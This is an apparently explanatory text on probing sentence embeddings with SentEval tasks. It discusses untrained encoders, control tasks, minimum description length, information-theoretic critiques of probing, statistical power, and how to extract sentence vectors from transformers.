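In the sentence "The hobbits waited while the wizard packed his pipe", both verbs are in the past tense, so the rule gets Tense right without finding the main verb. But two of the three nouns are singular, so the rule wrongly labels the subject as singular.

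The best of the 24 encoders scored 91.5% on Tense, below 95.2%, so we can't tell from the Tense scores whether any of them represents which verb is the main one.

On SubjNum the average beats the rule by 6.2 points, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation there. The average may also pick up forms such as "was" and "were", which agree with the subject, or give more weight to nouns for people, which are often subjects. The translation encoder beats the average by 8.2 points on SubjNum and 9.3 on ObjNum. These gaps are better evidence than the 90% score that the encoder represents sentence structure.

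Averaged word vectors also did well on TopConst, scoring 68.1% against 41.9% for word counts. Conneau and colleagues conjecture that word vectors encode abstract features such as part of speech, and that the mix of these features gives clues to the sentence's structure.

On BShift, the average of the word vectors scored 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because swapping two words leaves the average unchanged. Reversing two clauses should also leave it unchanged, but the score on CoordInv was 54.8%. With 10,000 test sentences, chance would rarely move a score by more than a point, so the intact and reversed sentences probably differ in something besides order, such as which words are capitalized.

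### Scores without training

The untrained BiLSTM-max did better than the average on every task except WC. The encoder trained on translation scored 10.1 points higher than the untrained one on TopConst, 7.2 higher on ObjNum, 4.5 higher on SubjNum and 0.3 higher on Tense, but 30.5 points lower on WC. An 89.5% score on Tense is therefore almost no evidence of what an encoder learns from translating, since the ready-made word vectors were enough for 89.1%.

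Random weights can help because a recurrent network multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. An early word goes through more multiplications than a late one, so its trace in the state depends on its position. This gives the probe some information about word order, which it needs for BShift. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* shows in its appendix that max-pooling in an untrained network then picks values fairly evenly from all the words, with some preference for the first and last.

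The result on SOMO is harder to explain. The untrained encoder scored 73.3%. Six of the seven trained versions scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, and the seventh, trained on entailment, scored 62.1%. Information about position shouldn't help, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues concluded that other biases in the architecture must explain the scores, and that training adds little to them.

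They also saw signs that the encoder wasn't detecting odd words the way people do. In the preliminary comparison with human judges, a probe on the untrained encoder labelled 83% of the sentences as modified, when only 52% were. It correctly rejected the "reunite" sentence mentioned earlier, but it also rejected many normal ones for no visible reason. Even if it caught every modified sentence, its accuracy on those sentences could be no higher than 69%, which is below the 73.3% reported for the full test set.

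A later experiment didn't reproduce the SOMO result. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested several kinds of random encoder, and their random BiLSTM scored 49.7% on SOMO, no better than guessing. Their encoder trained on entailment scored 53.0%. Wieting and Kiela used different word vectors, longer embeddings and a logistic regression probe. The probe can't explain the difference, since Conneau and colleagues also got 73.0% with logistic regression.

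Wieting and Kiela found a flaw elsewhere that might account for it. Encoders process sentences in batches, with zeros added to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If max-pooling includes this padding, a zero replaces any value that would otherwise be negative, and the embedding depends partly on which other sentences were in the batch. SentEval sorts sentences by length before it forms batches. In several downstream datasets, the zeros then appeared mostly in one class, so a classifier could raise its score by detecting padding. In the film reviews, the zeros affected 23% of the embeddings, and 91% of those belonged to positive reviews.

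Wieting and Kiela didn't test this on SOMO, so the connection is only a possibility. The encoder in Conneau's 2017 work did pool over padding, and the 2018 scores would also fit this explanation. All eight versions of BiLSTM-last, which doesn't use max-pooling, scored between 49.6% and 55.6% on SOMO. But the same pattern would appear if max-pooling simply preserved the relevant information better. Until someone reruns the original encoders without padding, the 73% is weak evidence about either training or architecture.

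The broader finding about untrained encoders holds without SOMO. In the 2019 experiment, the random BiLSTM scored within about a point of the entailment encoder on Tense (86.6% against 86.8%), SubjNum (84.0% against 84.8%) and ObjNum (79.5% against 80.5%). Training helped more on tasks that depend on word order. On BShift, a trained SkipThought encoder scored 69.4%, against 55.2% for the random BiLSTM. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) treats the strong results of random encoders as confirmation that accuracy alone does not reflect what a representation encodes.

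"Untrained" is slightly misleading here, because the word vectors were trained on a great deal of text. When Wieting and Kiela replaced them with random vectors as well, accuracy on downstream tasks fell by an average of 5.4 points. A probing score thus depends on the word vectors, the architecture and the encoder's training, and only a comparison with an untrained copy isolates the effect of the encoder's training.

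### The encoder that copied the parser

The encoder trained to produce parse trees scored above the human bound on SubjNum (95.1% against 88.0%), ObjNum, Tense and TopConst. Conneau and colleagues concluded that it had copied the errors of the parser that supplied the labels.

On SubjNum, about 12 of every 100 labels are wrong, so a probe that scores 95.1% must agree with the parser on at least seven of those 12. On ObjNum, where 13.5 of every 100 labels are wrong, a probe with the same score must match at least 8.6 of them.

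The bound is a rough estimate, and the true share of correct SubjNum labels could plausibly be between about 83% and 92%. The translation encoder's 90.3% falls inside this range, so that encoder may not have copied any label errors, but the 95.1% score is well above the range.

This encoder's advantage comes only partly from copying. It also had the best score of any BiLSTM-max encoder on BShift, whose labels don't come from the parser. It scored 82.1%, compared with 73.7% for the encoder trained to translate into French. Learning to produce parse trees seems to have made the encoder more sensitive to word order. On SOMO and CoordInv, it did no better than the translation encoders.

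### A repeat on other embeddings

A month after the 2018 paper appeared, *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (Perone, Silveira and Paula, 2018) reported scores on the same ten tasks for 11 embeddings that other groups had released. These included averages of three kinds of word vector, two versions of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence.

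The redundancy effect held up, with plain averages scoring 86% to 87% on Tense and 78% to 80% on ObjNum. The larger version of Google's encoder scored 77.8% on SubjNum, lower than any of the plain averages, even though it had the best results on nearly all the sentence similarity tests. This agrees with the 2018 finding that the most useful encoders aren't always the ones whose vectors make grammar easiest to read.

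Averaged ELMo vectors scored 85.2% on BShift, compared with about 50% for most other averages. ELMo computes each word's vector from its context, so swapping two words changes the vectors and therefore their average. Averaged word2vec vectors scored 40.9%, nine points below chance. This shouldn't be possible for an embedding that doesn't encode word order, so something other than word order must have affected the score.

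Scores on SOMO were again much lower than in the original experiment. ELMo had the best score, at 59.2%, and InferSent, a BiLSTM-max encoder trained on entailment, reached 55.8%.

### Correlations with downstream tasks

Conneau and colleagues also asked whether encoders that do well on a probing task do well on downstream tasks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the encoders rank in the same order on two tasks and −1 if the order is reversed. They calculated it over more than 40 embeddings, including variants not among the 24 encoders described above.

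WC correlated positively with every downstream task. The researchers took this to mean that information about which words are present helps a lot with such tasks. SOMO and CoordInv had the next largest numbers of positive correlations. TopConst and the two number tasks correlated negatively with several tests of sentiment and similarity. This might reflect how those tests were built, since one of them, SICK-R, deliberately pairs active sentences with passive ones that mean the same thing.

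Scores on SentLen correlated negatively with scores on most downstream tasks. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the more a model abstracts away from length, the more capacity it has for interesting features. Their other evidence was that the translation encoders' SentLen scores fell during training while their translations improved.

But the correlation could also come from two unusual encoders. The autoencoder and the parse-tree encoder preserved sentence length best and classified film reviews worst (68.3% and 65.2%, compared with at least 75.6% for the other BiLSTM-max encoders). Both must produce an output that follows the input word by word, so tracking length obviously helps them, and their training has little to do with opinions about films. The rank correlation between SentLen and film reviews is −0.79 for all eight BiLSTM-max encoders. Without these two it is −0.54, which could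 easily arise by chance among six encoders.

The pattern reversed when the set of embeddings changed. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, calculated the correlations for the 11 embeddings that Perone and colleagues had tested. SentLen had the highest average correlation with downstream tasks, 0.83, and WC had the lowest, 0.04.

ELMo was the best at predicting length and came first on five of nine downstream classification tasks, so an encoder didn't have to discard length to do well. Plain averages did well on WC but only moderately on downstream tasks, while the larger version of Google's encoder scored 54.2% on WC and was among the best downstream. The encoders tested in 2018 had the same word vectors and similar architectures, whereas the 11 embeddings differed in almost everything, including their size, which ranged from 300 to 4,800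 numbers.

Increasing vector size alone can raise both probing and downstream scores. Wieting and Kiela expanded word vectors from 300 numbers to 4,096 by multiplying them by a random matrix, a step that involves no learning about language. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 64.4% on the probing task SentLen and from 81.5% to 88.8% on question classification, a downstream task.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) reports a correlation that a third variable explains. The researchers compared ways to estimate how many propositions, or separate statements, a sentence contains. Token count correlated with the human annotation at 0.81, higher than two of their three probes. When they controlled for sentence length, the token count's correlation was indistinguishable from zero, while the probes' correlations remained clearly positive. Correlations across encoders need similar controls for size and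 training task.

A stricter test of the claim about length is to train one model further in different ways. Giorgi, Nitski and colleagues (2020) provide the data for this in *DeCLUTR*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to give similar embeddings to passages from the same part of a document, while still training it to predict hidden words. They compared the result with the original RoBERTa and with a version that other researchers had trained on entailment. All three produce embeddings of 768 numbers.

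| Version of RoBERTa | SentLen | WC | SOMO | Downstream average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 59.7 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Trained on nearby passages | 84.6 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 79.1 |
| Trained on entailment | 69.2 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 77.2 |

Both kinds of training improved the downstream average. One made length easier to read from the embedding and the other made it much harder, so a model can improve downstream without discarding length. WC scores also rose in one case and fell in the other. SOMO scores fell in both, although SOMO was among the tasks with the most positive correlations in 2018. These results come from only one starting model, but that avoids the differences in size and architecture that complicate the other comparisons.

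A broader measure may predict usefulness better than most single probing tasks do. *Vec2Sent* (2020) describes regenerating sentences from their embeddings. An encoder's score for recovering the right words in the right order predicted its results on 14 downstream tasks better than seven of the ten SentEval probing tasks did, and much better than WC. But SBERT, the best encoder overall on the downstream tasks, did rather badly on most of the regeneration measures.

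The correlations also change with the language. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* repeated the comparison in several languages and found little systematic correlation. Length correlated positively with downstream results only in English and negatively only in Georgian. WC correlated positively with sentiment classification in every language except Georgian.

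## How the probe and its training data affect the score

A probe's score depends on both the information in the vectors and what the probe can learn to compute from them. Suppose an encoder only stored the letters of a sentence as a list of numbers. A large enough network, trained on enough labelled sentences, could find the main verb among those letters and identify its tense. It would score well even though the encoder had done no grammatical analysis.

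SentEval's 100,000 training sentences per task help a complex probe extract information, but they also give it more opportunity to learn the task itself.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They probed single words instead of sentences, mainly with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives one word's vector and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

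The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "dog" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag in every sentence of the training and test data. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

The vectors came from the first of ELMo's two context-dependent layers, and the training data from about 40,000 sentences.

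| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, after reducing the vector to 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes do almost equally well on the real task. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all the extra power goes into memorising. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was the usual precaution against this, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the one-layer network, to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. Cutting the training data also worked much better, because the real tags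 take fewer examples to learn than random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with a few hundred hidden units are needlessly large. The probes in the main SentEval experiments were close to that size, with 50 to 200 hidden units.

The more selective probe isn't always the better choice. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A one-layer network got 92.3% right and the simplest probe 89.0%, which suggests that the simpler probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure. But the network also scored 93.0% on a control task in which each word always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the network here.

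Selectivity can also change how vectors compare. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on the real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3%, almost as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relies more on recognising individual words, which is often enough to guess a tag.

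The control score depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the vectors, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts a model for a property instead of attaching a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity, the real-task score minus the control score, would have ranked it the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a probe must learn random labels without help from the vectors, since the vectors may already contain the information needed to look the labels up.

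Control tasks are still used to probe words. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied one to part-of-speech tags. Researchers still often choose which results to put first by accuracy. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) probed vectors from Llama models for aspects of word meaning, using linear probes and multilayer networks. They reported only the networks in the main text because these scored higher. They put the linear results in an appendix, along with a random-label control that a reviewer had requested.

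### Random labels for whole sentences

The control task doesn't work for sentences because most sentences occur only once in a large text, while a word like "dog" occurs many times. Hewitt and Liang point out that no probe can predict a word's control label better than chance if the word was missing from the training data. Likewise, if a researcher gives every SentEval sentence its own random label, the training set doesn't help to predict the test labels, and every probe scores about 50% on a two-class task.

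If a control task gives sentences random labels that don't depend on anything recurring, a probe can only guess the labels of new sentences, so with two equally likely labels it would score 50% and selectivity would be accuracy minus 50. The translation encoder's selectivity on Tense, where its accuracy is 89.5%, would be 39.5. A linear probe and an enormous network would lose the same 50 points, so selectivity would rank them exactly as accuracy does and would not measure memorising. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", without requiring the labels to depend on anything that recurs. Taken literally, this definition produces the same uninformative control task for sentences. High selectivity would then be no evidence for the review's interpretation that the probe succeeds because the representation encodes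 the property.

A probe can learn a control task only if the labels are tied to something that appears in both the training and test data. For Tense, the obvious candidate is the main verb. Each form, such as "waited", would get a random label, shared by every sentence with that form as its main verb. But no main-verb form appears in both the training and test data of the SentEval datasets, so a probe couldn't learn this control. The split prevents the memorising that control tasks are meant to expose, at least for the word that decides the label. A probe could still use other recurring features of the sentence.

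The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which of a model's hidden states will succeed when patched, meaning copied into another run. States from early positions in the chain of reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore built controls around position. In one, they give all states at the same position the same random label. In another, they shuffle the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control.

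The same shuffling would work for TreeDepth. A researcher could swap the depth labels among sentences of equal length and measure how well a probe predicts them from length alone. Each such control rules out only one shortcut, which researchers must identify in advance.

Another solution is to measure memorisation on the training data, where a probe can learn a random label even if its sentence never recurs. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) shuffled the labels and recorded how well each probe could fit them. The result depends strongly on the probe's size. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 sentences, unless their vectors are arranged in some special way, but it can't fit random labels for 100,000. A network with 200 hidden units has more than 800,000 weights and could memorise far more random labels than the linear probe.

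### Description length

Accuracy doesn't show how many examples a probe needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* replaces accuracy with a measure that does. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors of a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the fewest bits she needs to send the labels to Bob, which is a small number if the vectors make the labels easy to predict.

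A probe helps because it assigns a probability p to each possible label, and an efficient code can send the correct label in about −log₂ p bits. The correct label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, 1 bit if the probe gave it 0.5, and 3.3 bits if the probe made a confident mistake and gave it only 0.1.

Bob also needs the probe. In the version called the online code, he trains it himself. He and Alice agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

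L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | h)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. The sum covers every later label y, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

For 10,000 labels split evenly between past and present tense, K is 2, and sending them all without a probe takes 10,000 bits. This table uses invented figures to show how the number of bits might fall as the probe learns.

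| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | none | 1.00 | 500 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 |
| 2,001–5,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1,500 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 5,000 | 0.38 | 1,900 |
| All | | 0.50 on average | 5,000 |

The compression is 10,000 / 5,000 = 2. Now suppose a probe trained on a second encoder's vectors ends up equally good but learns more slowly at first, with code lengths of 1.00, 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.38 bits per label. The total rises to 6,250 bits and the compression falls to 1.6. Accuracy after training on 5,000 labels could be identical for the two encoders.

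The researchers also used a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights along with the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, so a task with a simple solution gets a short code. Earlier researchers had shrunk the probe or its training set by hand to bring out differences between vectors. The variational code accounts for the size of the probe and the online code accounts for the amount of data, so neither has to be adjusted by hand.

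The main test repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths here are for the online code and are given in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, no context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
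| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In the top row, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags need a message almost twice as long. With vectors that ignore context, the probe always gives a word the same tag, which suits the control task but not a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. Memorising thousands of arbitrary tags still takes far more data than learning the real pattern. The variational code led to the same conclusion. It also removes units the probe doesn't need, and from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

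Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these context-free vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of ELMo's first and second layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

Untrained encoders did well in the SentEval experiments, but code length separates them from trained encoders more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, the first layer of ELMo scored 97.8% when trained and 95.7% with random weights, and the code for the random version was 53% longer. The variational and online codes sometimes disagree. On coreference, the untrained second layer had a slightly shorter variational code than the trained one, but a clearly longer online code.

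Compression figures can be compared fairly only between vectors tested on the same dataset. The early labels take the most bits to encode, so a larger dataset gives a higher figure even if the vectors stay the same. With another 90,000 labels at 0.38 bits each, the compression in the example rises from 2 to about 2.6. Unequal classes also raise the figure. If 90% of the labels in a two-class task are "singular", a code that ignores the vectors and uses only this proportion needs 0.47 bits per label, a compression of 2.1.

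### The argument from information theory

Control tasks and description length both rely on a distinction between what the vector contains and what the probe learns. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this distinction doesn't make sense if "contains" has its standard meaning in information theory.

The standard measure is mutual information. For a property T and a representation R,

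I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation R, and it is 1 bit for balanced tense labels. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on R can increase the information about the property. An embedding is computed from the sentence, so it can't hold more information about tense than the sentence does.

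The vectors usually hold as much information about tense as the sentence itself. If every sentence gets a different set of vectors, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them and determine its tense. Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and considered it practically impossible for two sentences to produce identical vectors. An average of word vectors does lose information, because it discards word order. But an untrained encoder that keeps sentences distinct holds as much information as a trained one, and so does the list of letters in the earlier example.

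On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available. A probe's average loss in bits is never below H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) never overestimates the information, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. Choosing a probe for its selectivity would give a worse estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation, since people have to memorise words to learn a language. They noted that a control task removes the ambiguity of real language, so its ideal solution is a lookup table.

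Their own experiments did not match this theory. They tagged parts of speech in eleven languages using a multilingual version of BERT and fastText, whose vectors ignore context. BERT's vectors should hold at least as much information, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. Yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, it was 0.13 bits lower for BERT than for fastText, which is impossible for the true quantities. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training a good enough probe with limited data. They concluded that future work should define and measure how easily a probe can extract information, which they had not attempted.

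Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the theorem but drew a different conclusion from it, that mutual information isn't what probing should estimate. A readable document is more informative in practice than an encrypted copy, but both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the measure ignores the computation needed for decryption.

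Their alternative builds on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which defines information relative to a family of permitted functions, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can achieve. Under this definition, a computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does for a reader without the key. A high score for a linear probe on Tense then supports the specific claim that the encoder has put tense into a form that a linear function can use. Allowing larger probes weakens the claim being tested.

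Researchers usually compare a representation with a baseline by training one probe on each and subtracting the scores. If the representation has lost something that the baseline contains, the loss can hide what the representation has added. The 2021 paper also improves on this method with conditional probing, which trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds. With simple subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the word vectors faded, while the part that comes from context lasted much longer. The same method could show what a sentence encoder adds to averaged word vectors on SubjNum, where simple subtraction may understate it.

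Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between vector and probe within mutual information itself. A probe's average cost is

H(T) − I(T; R) + D

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The cost can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned to use it well, and the score alone doesn't tell which. They also argued that selectivity and the baseline comparison used by Pimentel and colleagues should select much the same probes. Their evidence for this is weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because accuracy and cost in bits were no better correlated with each other.

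Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original critics, also revised their position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they measured the information available to a learner that has seen a limited number of examples. Under this measure, processing can add information, and longer vectors can hurt. With very little data, the learner overfitted to BERT's vectors and made worse predictions than simple label frequencies gave. They recommend reporting a curve over different amounts of data, which is similar to the online code.

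*Pareto Probing* argues against judging probes by accuracy or simplicity alone. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is one that merely identifies the word, since a very simple probe can use little else. Judging by accuracy alone leads researchers to build the best possible tagger without learning anything about the vectors. The paper therefore plots the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. Even on these curves, fastText often did better than BERT on simple tagging tasks, but BERT was far ahead on full parsing. This suggests that part of the problem was that the tagging tasks were too easy to need context.

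### How design choices change the ranking of encoders

Most users of SentEval want to know which of several encoders is better, rather than how much information about tense an embedding provides. The choice of probe would matter little to them if every probe ranked the encoders the same way. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* tested whether the ranking depends on the probe, using seven encoders: averaged word vectors; a combination of their averages, minima and maxima; a random LSTM; InferSent; QuickThought (a relative of SkipThought); the translation-based LASER; and averaged BERT vectors.

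The researchers used nine English tasks, six from SentEval and three new ones on passive voice, subject-verb agreement and subject-verb distance. They trained four kinds of classifier on training sets of six sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. The classifiers were logistic regression, a neural network, naive Bayes (which treats each number in the vector as separate evidence) and a random forest (in which many decision trees vote). For each task, they correlated the seven encoders' scores under one setting with their scores under another, then averaged the correlations over the tasks. They counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2.

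| Classifiers compared | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and neural network | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Neural network and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Neural network and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

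SentEval's two classifiers, logistic regression and a neural network, agree fairly well, but naive Bayes gives largely unrelated results for the same encoders.

Training size also affected the results, though less strongly. With the classifier held fixed, the average correlation between results at two training sizes was 0.81 for logistic regression, 0.84 for the neural network, 0.85 for the random forest and 0.67 for naive Bayes. The lowest correlation for any pair of sizes was 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.42 for the neural network. Results at 2,000 sentences and at SentEval's standard 100,000 agreed least with the others, and those at 10,000 and 20,000 agreed most.

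To find the most typical setting, the researchers identified the ranking of encoders with the most support on each task and scored each combination of classifier and training-set size by how closely it matched that ranking. The highest possible score was 9, one point for each task. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences scored highest (7.6), followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3) and the random forest with 100,000 (7.2). The neural network scored about 7 with 10,000 to 30,000 sentences.

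This doesn't show that 100,000 sentences give wrong answers. A setting counts as stable if it agrees with the other settings tested, and the researchers warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a region of truth. If rankings change gradually as data grows, this measure also favors sizes in the middle of the range, because their rankings will be closer to the rest. And with only seven encoders, a correlation can change considerably when two of them swap places.

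The balance between classes had a large effect on scores for some tasks. The researchers made one class five or ten times as common as the other in the training data for four two-class tasks. On BShift and subject-verb agreement, the encoders' scores still correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with their scores from balanced data. On SubjNum and passive voice, the correlation was typically zero.

They then tested the encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian, using logistic regression and, where the data allowed, roughly 10,000 sentences per task. The English results mostly didn't hold in these languages. An encoder's scores across tasks in English usually had no correlation, or a weak positive one, with its scores in another language. When they compared the seven encoders on one task at a time, only BShift gave positive correlations between all pairs of languages. On subject-verb agreement, the correlation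 between English and Turkish was negative. Results in the other three languages were more similar to each other than to the English results, which the researchers attribute to English having few inflections and a fixed word order.

Differences between the datasets may explain part of this. The Turkish data for SubjNum has only 4,093 sentences, with one class five times as common as the other, and the ratio for Turkish passive voice is six to one. In English, imbalance alone had eliminated the correlation on these two tasks. In the three languages, the word-content task has 30 possible words instead of 1,000. By contrast, Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska took English and Polish sentences from the same set of translations and made the datasets equal in size, and their results for the two languages mostly agreed.

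### How much data a comparison needs

Training size affects what a probe can learn, while the number of test sentences limits how small a difference between two probes a researcher can detect. If both probes label the same test sentences, the useful evidence comes from the sentences that only one of them gets right. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of sentences that only the first probe gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. Suppose b is 550 and c is 450 in a test set of 10,000 sentences. The first probe is then one percentage point more accurate, and χ² is 10, above the usual threshold of 3.84. With 1,000 test sentences and the same proportions, the counts are 55 and 45 and χ² is only 1, so the same one-point lead could easily be chance.

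Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used this test to find how much data various comparisons need. They drew samples of different sizes from four SentEval tasks and calculated each comparison's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. The usual target is 80%.

The number of test sentences needed depended mostly on the size of the difference. On BShift, 256 test sentences were enough to tell BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled sentences, because the scores were about 13 points apart. BERT and averaged GloVe word vectors differed by only a few points on Tense, where 1,024 test sentences were too few and 4,096 were enough. Logistic regression and a small neural network differed by about one point on BShift with BERT's vectors, and even 16,384 test sentences weren't enough to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues concluded that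 there may be no real difference to find in such a comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a formula for the number of training sentences, based on a theoretical limit on a classifier's error. Its recommendations are hard to defend because the limit depends on the number of possible classifiers, which they miscounted. With D + 1 weights that can each take 2³² values, there are (2³²)ᴰ⁺¹ possible classifiers, but they used 2³² × (D + 1). For 4,096-number embeddings and 65,536 training sentences, they calculated a maximum error of 0.039. The correct count gives about 1.7, which is useless as a limit because accuracy can't be off by more than 1. The power tests don't use the formula, so the mistake doesn't affect their results.

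SentEval's 10,000 test sentences are therefore enough to detect differences of a few points, but may be too few for differences of a few tenths of a point. Sahak and colleagues cited the 2022 study in support of their reduced datasets, but these have only 1,000 test sentences, about the number that was too few to separate BERT from GloVe on Tense. One of their significant results is an average drop of 0.45 points in BERT's Tense score after training on a paraphrase dataset, or four or five sentences out of 1,000. Their t-test compares two small groups of scores, so it reflects how much the scores vary within each group. If every run used the same 1,000 sentences, the test can't show whether a different 1,000 would give the same result.

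## Running the SentEval tasks on transformer language models

Each encoder in the 2018 experiments produced a single vector for the sentence. Transformers, the networks behind BERT, Llama and nearly all current language models, instead keep one vector per token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a 20-token sentence produces 640 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, but a SentEval probe takes only one vector. Researchers therefore have to choose a layer and a way to reduce that layer's vectors to one, and either choice can change a score by ten points or more.

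### Choosing a vector

In BERT, attention runs in both directions, so any token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. BERT also adds a marker to the start of every input. Researchers often use the marker's vector as the sentence embedding because the marker doesn't represent a word.

Llama and other models that generate text are decoders, a term that no longer implies a separate encoder. Each token in a decoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In "The hobbits waited patiently", the vector for "hobbits" stays the same whatever follows, and a marker at the start would have a vector with no information about the sentence. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. Averaging the token vectors mixes it with others that reflect only the first word, the first two words and so on.

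The last token has drawbacks too. The model uses its vector to predict what comes next, and in the SentEval sentences it is usually a punctuation mark. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* compared the last token's vector with the average of the token vectors at every layer of several Llama and Gemma models. It tested whether a sentence's vector lies closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. Averages generally did better, clearly on one dataset and only slightly on the other, even though the last token has access to the whole sentence.

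SentEval scores also depend on whether the sentence vector is an average or the start marker's vector. According to *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, BERT scores 61% on WC with averaged vectors and 50% with the start marker. Averaging may also raise scores on Tense and the number tasks through the voting effect described earlier.

### BERT, layer by layer

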